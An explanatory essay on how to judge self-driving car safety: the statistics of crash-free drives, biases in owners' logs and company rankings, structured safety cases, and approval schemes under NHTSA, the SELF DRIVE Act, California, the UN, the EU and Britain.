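The Dawn Project makes films for a campaign to ban Tesla's FSD. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, also runs Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for cars and aircraft. In August 2022 the group released footage of a Tesla Model 3 hitting a child-sized dummy on a California track at about 25 mph. Tesla called the film defamatory and demanded that the group take it down. Tesla's supporters questioned whether FSD had been on, and some filmed their own cars stopping, in a few cases for real children. NHTSA warned the public not to try such tests.

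In June 2025 the group staged another demonstration in Austin, in which a Tesla drove past a stopped school bus and hit a child dummy. The group said this happened eight times. Viewers also need the total number of runs to judge the failure rate. If there were only eight runs, the car's true failure rate in that set-up was very probably above two in three. If the car failed in eight of 40 runs, the rate was 20%.

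A film of a failure can prove more than a film of a success. One successful stop shows only that the car sometimes stops for children, but one genuine collision disproves a claim that it always does. A single failure does not show how often the situation arises on ordinary roads, or whether a rival would have done better.

Neither O'Dowd's motives nor an owner's enthusiasm makes a test result false. Almost everyone who tests these cars has an interest in the outcome. Owners who post videos may hold Tesla shares or earn money from their channels, and a magazine may depend on carmakers for loan cars. Testers can make their motives matter less by publishing the procedure beforehand, buying the car from a dealer, letting the manufacturer watch, and releasing every run, including those that don't support their view. By that standard, a hostile group that releases complete records is a better source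 than a neutral one that publishes only highlights.

### Two hundred perfect drives

The most common evidence for self-driving cars is a personal record of trips on which nothing went wrong. Suppose an owner makes 200 drives without a failure. By the same reasoning as for crash-free miles, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149

That is about 1.5% per drive, or one failure in 67 drives. An owner who drives twice a day would see a failure about once a month.

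Brad Templeton, a consultant who worked on Google's self-driving car project before it became Waymo, wrote in Forbes in January 2026 that people see 200 perfect drives and conclude that the car is almost ready, when it may be only 1% of the way. The forum post *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla* (2026) quotes the passage. By Templeton's figures, human drivers have a minor crash about every 150,000 miles and a police-reported one every 500,000. If a drive averages 7.5 miles, 200 drives cover 1,500 miles, which is 1% of the distance between minor crashes.

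Showing with 95% confidence that a car matches human drivers would take longer still, about 450,000 miles or 60,000 drives without even a minor crash. The formula also assumes that each drive is an independent sample of the roads, but an owner who repeats one commute 200 times learns mainly about that commute.

Selective posting makes published records even less reliable. If 100 owners each took 200 drives in cars that fail on 1.5% of drives, about five would have no failures through luck alone, and those five would have the most impressive records to post.

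Templeton (2018), in *Waymo is first, but is Cruise second, and how can you tell?*, observes that a new team can usually drive demonstration routes within a year, so a passenger learns very little from an uneventful ride arranged by a developer. Templeton raised the idea of an independent service to verify developers' claims, and meanwhile looked for decisions that put a company's money and reputation at risk, such as removing the safety driver.

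Removing safety drivers is a better signal than a demonstration, but it is still a limited one. Cruise had removed its safety drivers before California suspended its permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work a year later.

### Owners' logs and robotaxi spotters

Some Tesla owners log their driving on the FSD Community Tracker, a volunteer website. They record the miles they drive with each software version and each time they take over, and they mark some of those interventions as critical. The site uses these logs to calculate the miles between interventions. This gives outsiders a record that Tesla doesn't provide, and it covers far more driving than any magazine could do.

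Contributors volunteer, however, and choose which drives to log. Suppose 100 owners each make 100 ten-mile drives, and 400 of the 10,000 drives each include one critical intervention. The true rate is one critical intervention per 250 miles.

| What owners log | Logged miles | Logged interventions | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 400 | 250 |
| 90% of drives with an intervention, half of the rest | 51,600 | 360 | 143 |
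| Half of drives with an intervention, 90% of the rest | 88,400 | 200 | 442 |

Annoyed and proud owners can therefore report figures that differ threefold for the same driving. Keen owners may also install new versions first, so the early results for an update may come from different people and roads than the later ones. An owner who has learned that the car struggles at a particular junction may switch FSD off before reaching it, so no failure appears in the log.

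Owners also differ in what they call "critical", with one using the word for a near-collision and another for a missed turn. In 2024 AMCI Testing, a Californian firm, drove FSD for more than 1,000 miles and intervened over 75 times, about once every 13 miles. Owners' logs usually show much longer distances between interventions, partly because their headline figure leaves out those the owner considers minor. The logs are most useful for tracking one group of owners on familiar routes, where a sudden drop in distance after an update would be worth investigating.

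People who watch robotaxis from outside can't see how many miles the cars have driven. After Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed videos of the rides and estimated that the fleet had driven fewer than 10,000 miles. Templeton's average human driver would have a 98% chance of covering 10,000 miles without a police-reported crash, and a driver who crashed ten times as often would still have an 82% chance. A reader then noticed that two of the clips showed New York, not Austin. The writer agreed, and had been misled by the word "robotaxi" in the title and an empty driver's seat.

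Volunteers also note licence plates to estimate the size of a fleet. For example, if they spot 30 different cars one week and 30 the next, and 20 of the cars appear in both weeks, this suggests that they see about two-thirds of the fleet each week and that the fleet has about 45 cars. The method works only if every car is equally easy to spot, but cars that work at night or in the suburbs are harder to spot. Estimating mileage also requires guessing how far each car drives in a day, and errors in both estimates affect any crash rate calculated from them.

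Official registers can show how many robotaxis a company has, but not whether the cars carry passengers all day or sit in a depot. A Texas database listed 69 Tesla robotaxis in June 2026, up from 42 two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*.

### Ranking companies instead of cars

Market analysts rank developers by name, usually for investors and business customers. For years the best-known list was a leaderboard from the consultancy Navigant Research, which later became part of Guidehouse. Its analysts scored companies on strategy and execution without using a common driving test. Their criteria included partnerships, production plans and "staying power" as well as technology.

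The 2017 edition ranked Ford first and Waymo behind several traditional carmakers. The analysts had given credit for factories and sales networks, which would matter only once the software worked. That autumn Waymo began running cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2022 Ford withdrew its support from its self-driving partner, Argo AI, and Argo closed.

The Road to Autonomy Indices, launched in June 2026 by the research firm Autnmy AI, put more weight on what companies already do. They score each company from 0 to 100 on autonomous operations, scale, revenue, commercial partnerships, manufacturing and safety transparency. The first three make up 70% of the score, and driverless services that earn money count for far more than pilots with safety drivers. Waymo came first among robotaxi companies, followed by the Chinese developers Baidu Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, with Tesla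 fifth. Separate lists cover trucks, delivery robots and companies that license their software.

The inputs are public disclosures, but the algorithm that turns them into scores is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Some inputs must be estimates. Alphabet, for example, has long reported Waymo's revenue only as part of a larger group of businesses. Rob Grant, one of the firm's two founders, is a former Cruise executive, so he brings both knowledge of the industry and old rivalries.

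None of the six factors is a crash rate. Safety transparency covers what a company discloses, so a company could score well on it by publishing poor results in full. Transparency also has little effect on the overall score. If the last three factors share their 30% equally, a company with 90 on everything else and zero for transparency gets 81, while one with 70 on everything else and 100 for transparency gets 73.

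Investors may reasonably want to know which company is growing fastest, but growth is an imperfect measure of how safely its cars drive around pedestrians. A company whose cars crashed constantly would struggle to keep its permits and insurance, but a fleet can also grow because its owner has more money or its regulators are more lenient. Axios attributes Tesla's slow expansion partly to regulatory restrictions, which would hold a company back whether its cars drove well or badly.

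Some analysts do test the cars. According to electrive (2024), the consultancy P3 rated Chinese driver assistance in 2024 after trips through dense city traffic and on motorways, and ranked the Aito M9 first. The following year, the same model passed only three of Dongchedi's six highway hazard tests. The two results are compatible because a system can handle ordinary traffic smoothly and still fail when a stopped car suddenly appears ahead.

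Developers can then advertise whichever ranking suits them. A week after Dongchedi released its films, the Chinese developer DeepRoute.ai issued a press release, *DeepRoute.ai Earns Top Marks in IDC 2025 Assisted Driving Capability Assessment* (2025), about a study by the market research firm IDC. IDC graded six functions, and in the release DeepRoute.ai named the three in which it earned top scores.

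## Safety cases and government approval

The tests and statistics described so far are meant to measure every company's cars in the same way. Many safety engineers doubt that any single test can show that a self-driving car is safe. They want each developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A competent assessor would then look for flaws in it.

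In a safety case, the developer has to identify how its own car could hurt someone and explain why that is unlikely enough to accept. A fixed test covers only the dangers its designers thought of, but robotaxis can be dangerous for different reasons, even on the same streets. For example, one that relies on cameras may struggle with low sun, while one that relies on a detailed map may struggle with roadworks.

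The approach comes from other dangerous industries. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case for each installation, and a regulator had to accept it before the installation could operate.

### A safety case for one claim

Suppose Alder, the invented taxi company, wants to argue that its cars yield to pedestrians at night. That claim is too vague to check, so Alder instead claims that its taxis running software version 8 will fail to yield no more than once in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians after dark, on dry city streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph. Alder chose the maximum failure rate itself and would have to defend it.

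A car travelling at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels about 7 metres before braking and 18 metres while braking. It must therefore detect a pedestrian at least 25 metres away to stop in time. Alder can now divide its claim into four smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
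|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians at least 25 metres away | The software found all 60,000 pedestrians in night-time recordings from Alder's streets | The people who checked the recordings missed nobody | Someone in dark clothes whom both the checkers and the software missed |
| It predicts that they may cross, and yields | 2 million simulated encounters | Simulated pedestrians behave like real ones | People who step out more suddenly than the simulated ones do |
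| It stops within 25 metres | 200 braking tests on a track | The fleet's tyres and brakes are as good as the test car's | A taxi with worn tyres |
| It pulls over if rain starts or a sensor fails | Engineers disabled each sensor in turn | The software notices every kind of failure | A dirty lens that still produces a picture |

An assessor would check whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim. By the same arithmetic as for crash-free miles, 60,000 detections without a miss rule out a miss rate above one in 20,000, at 95% confidence. Misses could therefore use up half of Alder's allowance of one failure in 10,000, leaving the other half for the remaining sub-claims. If Alder had only 300 successful track runs with a dummy, it could rule out only miss rates above one in 100, which would not be enough to support the claim.

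The assumption about the recordings is the weakest part of this case. If the checkers overlooked a pedestrian, the software's failure to detect that person would not count as a miss. The assessor could ask Alder to drive the same streets with a heat-sensing camera and compare the results. If the camera showed that the software had missed three of 20,000 people, the estimated miss rate would be 1.5 in 10,000, already above the limit for the whole claim.

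A company also has to update its safety case when the car changes. If Alder released version 9 of its software, the braking tests would probably still apply, but Alder would have to rerun the recordings and simulations. It would also need to watch for real encounters that contradicted its assumptions.

### UL 4600 and Aurora's framework

The best-known American standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories, a product-safety organisation, first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, the critic of Tesla's crash statistics, led the drafting. The standard gives developers long lists of hazards and questions that they must either address or justify leaving out. It also calls for an independent assessment and for measurements after launch that show whether the argument's assumptions still hold. It sets no road test or acceptable crash rate.

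The lists in UL 4600 make it harder for a developer to overlook something, such as how a car will recognise a person in an unusual costume. But two companies can both follow the standard and accept different levels of risk, so following it doesn't show which is safer.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published a framework for its safety case in 2021. The framework's top claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: that the system drives proficiently, that it stays safe when something breaks, that the company keeps improving it, that it can withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. Aurora divides each into more detailed claims.

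Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* reports that Nat Beuse, then Aurora's vice president of safety and a former federal transport official, considered the framework more meaningful than disengagement counts or total miles because it shows engineers how much work remains. A list of claims has an obvious end point, which a mileage total lacks, provided that the company doesn't shorten the list when it falls behind.

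Aurora's safety case framework gave outsiders the structure of the argument but not the test results needed to judge it. Readers could see that Aurora intended to prove its trucks fail safely, but not how often a truck had failed to do so. In 2025 Aurora declared its safety case complete for a route between Dallas and Houston and began driverless deliveries. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora said the person was not needed for safety, but the public had too little evidence to judge that claim.

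### Who checks the argument

A company that writes its own safety case has a strong incentive to find it convincing. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. A contractor had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, with an outside adviser involved. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the case had treated it as paperwork to finish, and that they had missed serious dangers largely because they assumed an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

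An outside assessor is not enough if they share the company's assumptions or check only that every section of the safety case is complete. The assessor needs access to the raw evidence, time to look for counterexamples and the power to refuse approval. Governments differ in how much of this they require.

NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025) proposed a voluntary national program called AV STEP. Applicants would have submitted independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases and how well they followed industry standards. NHTSA would have used these assessments to set each company's terms of participation. Companies would also have reported at regular intervals and after certain events, with some of the information made public. In return, they could have received exemptions from federal vehicle standards, according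 to the law firm Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. In reasons quoted by the law firm Covington (2026), the agency said that industry comments suggested few companies would join and that safety advocates feared a voluntary program would not be comprehensive enough. According to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), NHTSA also concluded that newer initiatives, including wider use of exemptions, served its aims better. The first two reasons are good arguments against a voluntary scheme, and NHTSA's earlier experiments with voluntary disclosure support them. They also support a compulsory scheme, which NHTSA did not propose as a replacement.

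NHTSA approves some driverless cars before they carry paying passengers. If a car needs an exemption because it has no steering wheel, for example, the agency can now issue an "operational authorization" tailored to the company and its system's current abilities. It can widen or change the authorization's terms as the system develops. But driverless cars that keep their manual controls usually don't go through this review.

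### The SELF DRIVE Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill also known as H.R. 7390, would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system in the United States without a safety case. As introduced, the bill would require claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would describe the hardware and software, the operating domain, the hazard analysis and the manufacturer's criteria for judging performance. It would also describe how the car detects pedestrians, responds to school buses and emergency vehicles, obeys traffic laws and stops safely when it can't continue.

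With this list, every company would answer some of the same questions, but each would still set its own pass mark. One could accept a failure to yield once in 10,000 encounters and another once in 100,000, and both could have a complete safety case. NHTSA could write "objective content requirements", but an official can check that a hazard analysis is present much more easily than judge whether it is good.

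Manufacturers would have to give NHTSA the safety case only "upon request". Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they would not need approval before selling the car because self-certification would continue. Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, criticised this part of the draft at a hearing in January 2026. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that companies were not required to submit the cases "routinely in any form".

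The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) objected that the draft would override state rules without setting a federal standard for how the cars must perform. In the bill as introduced, a state could not ban the sale of a system whose manufacturer had developed a safety case, even if no regulator had read it. States would keep control of traffic laws, vehicle registration and insurance, and injured people could still sue.

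Supporters emphasise the lack of any national framework. The bill's sponsor, Republican Bob Latta, presented it as a way to settle open questions about public and passenger safety (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly supported the draft in its *Letter for the Record* (2026).

A more direct reply to Brooks is that, under the bill, NHTSA could demand any company's safety case, and a manufacturer that sold a system without one would be breaking federal law. An agency with few specialists might also do better to study a few cases closely than to skim hundreds. This defence would be reasonable if NHTSA regularly asked for cases before launch, but if it waited for a crash, it would read the case too late to prevent that crash. Requiring companies to file every case would add little to their work,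 since they would already have written them, and NHTSA could still choose which to study.

The bill's data provisions might do more than its safety cases to help people compare companies. Each manufacturer would report its total automated miles every quarter, and NHTSA would collect crash reports in a national repository. The repository would cover much the same serious crashes that companies report to NHTSA now. If NHTSA published both sets of figures, researchers could calculate a basic crash rate for every developer.

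However, confidentiality rules could keep some of the data private, and the mileage reports would end five years after the final rule. The bill would not require companies to report miles by type of road. It also would not require them to report cars that stop in traffic without crashing, although Representative Lori Trahan requested that data at the January hearing after Waymo's problems during the San Francisco power cut. The new system would replace NHTSA's Standing General Order for automated driving, and companies could have 30 days or more to report crashes. They now have five days to report the most serious ones.

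On February 10, 2026, a House subcommittee sent the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11. A Republican and a Democrat had announced the draft together, but the subcommittee split along party lines, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. In June, the website Congress Docket still listed that vote as the latest action. The bill's deadline for the repository rule, September 30, 2026, has passed. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

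A separate House bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, takes a similar approach to driverless trucks. The bill, which the House transport committee approved in May, would require a safety case showing that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a conventional one. Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* reports a truck driver's objection that companies would in effect certify themselves. Every company would still have to make the same comparison, although "as safe as a conventional truck" leaves room to choose a favourable human benchmark.

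### California's permit

California already requires companies to submit a safety case to get a permit. Under the April 2026 rules, the case must cover at least 14 safety areas, and the DMV evaluates its substance and may use outside experts. Some companies complained that the requirement went further than UL 4600's definition of a safety case, and others worried about revealing confidential information to outsiders. According to Covington, the DMV rejected the complaint about UL 4600 and said that confidentiality terms in the experts' contracts would protect the companies' information.

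Companies must also test with a driver, and then without one, before starting commercial service. A light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles in total before driverless commercial service. That is a useful minimum but weak evidence of safety. Even with no police-reportable crashes in those miles, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per million miles, more than seven times the human rate that IIHS found. The approval decision therefore has to depend mainly on the other parts of the safety case.

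Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. Leaving it undefined gives officials flexibility in judging very different vehicles, but neither companies nor the public can tell in advance what level of risk the DMV will accept. The DMV can require a new review when a company makes any of seven kinds of change, such as operating on more days or at a different level of automation.

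California's scheme requires a government reviewer to assess a company's safety case before its cars can go on the road, which the House bill would not do. The public may still see little of the safety case. Waymo won a court order in 2022 to keep parts of an earlier application secret, and a safety case would contain much of the same kind of information. The state's powers may also change, because the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, have promised to challenge the rules in court, and some federal politicians want to override them.

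Approval also isn't final. Waymo had a deployment permit when the DMV barred its cars from freeways in November 2026 for driving through construction zones. That driving was what safety cases call a defeater, meaning evidence that undermines a safety claim.

### The United Nations, the European Union and Britain

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless cars. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, run credible tests and provide evidence that their cars pose no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor the cars in service and equip them to record data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as the basis of the scheme. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules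 adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

The forum adopted two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. In Europe and Japan, a government authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other countries that apply the same UN regulation generally accept that approval. The United States, China and Canada belong to a separate agreement, under which each country writes the common rules into its own law.

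The United States voted in favour, but the regulation does not bind American companies at home. NHTSA would first have to propose its own rule and consult the public. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries are expected to start this process and may adopt all or part of the regulation. A country that finds it cannot do so tells the UN forum why. If NHTSA kept self-certification, American manufacturers might have to write the same kind of safety case as European ones without having to show it to anyone before launch.

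François Guichard, secretary of the UN working group that drafted the rules, says their greatest value is that they replace separate national approaches with a common framework, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). That should save developers from rebuilding their safety evidence for every country. But the results may not be comparable, because the regulation has to cover everything from slow shuttles to motorway cars. *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, says the standard requires vehicles to be at least as safe as a human driver, but describes the demands on driving skill as modest.

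Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. A manufacturer submits its safety evidence to a national approval authority, which audits the company's safety management and has the vehicle tested. Each country still decides whether and where the vehicles may operate. As adopted, the scheme covered at most 1,500 cars of one type a year. In March 2025 the European Commission promised to extend it.

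The EU regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another figure. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles. To show by driving alone that it met this limit, a fleet would need to drive 750 million miles without a death, almost three times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. A fleet cannot drive that far before launch, so an authority that wants an answer by then has to rely on argument, simulation and tests.

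Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to improve road safety overall. This standard is stricter than the usual human benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Without a crash rate for careful drivers alone, the government will have to judge whether cars meet the standard partly by how they behave in particular situations.

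The Act makes a named company responsible for how each authorised car drives. It also provides for a public register of authorisations, independent investigation of incidents and annual government reports on how the cars perform. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain. It planned to allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

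### What a pass tells the public

| Scheme | Who reviews the argument | What the public would see | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV STEP | Independent assessor, then NHTSA | Some company reports | Withdrawn in June 2026 |
| SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced | NHTSA, if it asks | Crash data and perhaps mileage, but not the safety case | Passed by a subcommittee in February 2026 |
| California permits | DMV, with outside experts if needed | Notice of the application and the decision | Adopted in April 2026 |
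| UN regulation | Approval authority, or whatever each country decides | Depends on the country | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU rules of 2022 | National approval authority and its testers | Mainly the fact of approval | In use, with a cap on numbers when adopted |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Government | Register, investigations and annual reports | Full scheme planned for late 2027 |

An approval shows that a regulator accepted a system for a particular use. If Alder may drive only on dry streets at up to 30 mph, while Birch may also drive in heavy rain at 45 mph, Birch has satisfied the regulator about harder driving conditions, but the public still would not know which company's cars are safer on a dry street at 30 mph, or whether either barely passed. If different regulators issued the approvals, even the comparison of conditions would be doubtful.

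Governments could publish more without releasing trade secrets. A summary of a few pages could list each main claim, the software version, the pass mark, the amount of evidence and the weaknesses the assessor found. It could also name the assessor and whoever paid for the work. Alder could say that it had checked 60,000 pedestrians without revealing how its sensors work, and readers would at least know whether a claim rested on 60,000 encounters or 300. Companies would probably try to turn the summaries into advertising, so the assessor or the regulator should write them.

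Summaries written around each company's own claims would still be hard to compare. Regulators could require every developer with a similar operating domain to address a short list of common claims, using the same definitions. For a claim about yielding at night, regulators would have to define an encounter, a failure to yield and the kinds of street that count. Each company could then argue the rest of its safety case in its own way.

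Suppose that after a year of service Alder reports 3 failures to yield in 60,000 night-time encounters, and Birch reports none in 20,000. Birch's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 in 10,000, and Alder's as high as 1.3 in 10,000, so the figures don't support ranking either company first. They would show that both had made the same claim, how much evidence each had, and how many more encounters Birch would need before its record was meaningful evidence of a low failure rate.
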